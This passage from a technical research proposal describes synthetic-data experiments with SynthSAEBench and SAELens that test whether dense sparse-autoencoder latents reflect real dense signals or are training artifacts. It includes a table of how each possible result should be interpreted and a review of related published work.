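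### Dense latents when nothing dense was planted

The sparse-only runs give the most direct evidence on whether dense latents are artifacts, because they show how many latents fire on more than 10% of samples when the data contain no dense component.

Some dense latents are expected, because about fifteen of SynthSAEBench's planted features fire often enough to count as dense. The raw count is also unreliable, because about thirteen planted features fire near the cutoff, on between 8% and 12% of samples. Slightly wrong thresholds could therefore add or remove several dense latents without any change in what the SAE has learned. The useful number is how many dense latents do not closely match any of the frequent planted features.

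A cleaner version caps every firing probability at 5%. The cap changes about sixty features and lowers the true L0 by less than 3. The correct number of dense latents is then zero, so any that appear must come from mixing several features, leakage between overlapping directions, or some other effect of training.

Even after a clean result here, a dense latent could still represent many sparse features with a common component. To test this, the generator can include 600 features that each fire on about 0.3% of samples, too rarely for a 4,096-latent SAE to represent them one by one, and that each have a component of 0.5 along the same unit vector $u$. If they fire independently, at least one is on in 84% of samples, and the activation varies along $u$ with a standard deviation of about 3. That is close to the strength of one direction in the rank-8 subspace at 10% of the variance, even though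 the generator contains no dense variable.

The experimenter can then repeat the retraining procedure of Sun and colleagues on this dataset and on one with a real $Ut$ term, and widen the dictionary to 16,384 latents. Only the widening should give different results on the two datasets. If it doesn't, even here where we know which dataset has the $Ut$ term, it would be poor evidence in a language model.

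### What each result would imply

| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| Sparse-only SAEs have many excess dense latents | Training can create dense latents from sparse data, so finding them in a real SAE is weak evidence of a dense signal |
| The excess is near zero without $Ut$ and near $2r$ with a strong $Ut$ | Dense latents can be a correct response to a dense signal, and a loss that penalises them would discard or split it |
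| Sparse recovery falls at the original L0 but matches the sparse-only run at L0 plus $r$ | Dense latents were taking places from sparse ones, and a higher L0 is enough to fix this |
| MCC stays low at both L0 values, with small principal angles | The SAE found the dense subspace but mixed it into the sparse latents, or mixed the sparse features with one another |
| MCC holds up but F1 falls | The decoder directions are right, and the dense signal is triggering latents at the wrong times |
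| The SAE reconstructs the dense part well, but the principal angles are large | Many sparse latents share the dense signal, so removing the dense latents would not remove it |
| The position curve does less damage than the Gaussian with the same variances | Tests with Gaussian subspaces overstate the cost of encoding position |
| Centering restores recovery with $\mu$ alone but not with $\mu$ and $Ut$ together | Fixing the offset is necessary, but the varying component does separate harm |

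The second row applies only when $Ut$ is strong, because an SAE leaves much of a weak subspace in the reconstruction error. Otherwise, few dense latents would mean that the signal was too weak for the SAE to encode much of it.

### Existing tools and published runs

SynthSAEBench is part of SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. The benchmark's `bias` setting can already produce an offset of any size in a random direction. According to Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the library also computes MCC, explained variance, F1, L0 and the number of dead latents.

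The documentation lists no varying dense subspace, position curve, principal angles or count of dense latents. For small experiments, SAELens accepts custom functions that modify the feature coefficients before it builds the activation. An experimenter could therefore reserve $r$ features with perpendicular directions and overwrite their coefficients with Gaussian numbers of either sign. SAELens would count these as ordinary planted features, so the experimenter would have to remove them before computing MCC and the true L0. Decode Research describes these functions only for the small-scale generator. For the full benchmark, it may be simpler to draw activations from the existing model and add $\mu$, the curve and $Ut$ afterwards.

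The published planted experiment with a larger offset is by Simon and colleagues, who found that centering restored recovery at a $\gamma$ of 40. The proposed test would extend that experiment to hierarchy, correlation and a narrow dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the activation dimension, the strength and rank of the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of the coefficients and the depth of the hierarchy, but reported no runs with a different bias.

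Published tests have planted sparse subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found that planted features confined to a subspace left traces in the reconstruction error. They took samples in which exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's direction back to the error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres matched the confined features much better than the original latents did. This worked because each feature was absent from most samples, whereas a Gaussian subspace that is always present does not form separate clusters.

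*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* added Gaussian-like noise to every sample, with 1% of the squared norm of the activations. But the noise was equally strong in all 768 dimensions, so the test gives little evidence about the effect of a few strong dense directions.

### Dense signals that depend on the sparse features

The proposed generator draws the dense signals independently of the sparse features, which is unrealistic for signals such as position. An SAE that separates independent signals could still mix correlated ones, so it could pass this test and still fail on a language model.

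The generator can make the features depend partly on $t$. SynthSAEBench uses 25 shared random numbers to make groups of features fire together, and an experimenter could use some of the same numbers as the coordinates of $t$. A feature that fires on 1% of samples and has a correlation of 0.1 with one of these coordinates before thresholding would fire on about 1.6% of samples when the coordinate is two standard deviations above its mean, and on 0.6% when it is two below. Repeating the test at several strengths of dependence would show how quickly recovery deteriorates, but not which strength or pattern to expect in a real model.

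There is also evidence that real activations have structure this generator cannot copy. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2 (2024)* built artificial activations from SAE latents and compared GPT-2's responses to small perturbations of these and of real activations. With real activations, the final layer hardly changes until the perturbation reaches a certain size, and then changes abruptly. Artificial activations behaved much like real ones only when the researchers controlled the sparsity of the latents and the cosine similarities between them, and even then the initial range of little change was less pronounced. Random planted directions lack these similarities, and adding dense terms does not restore them.
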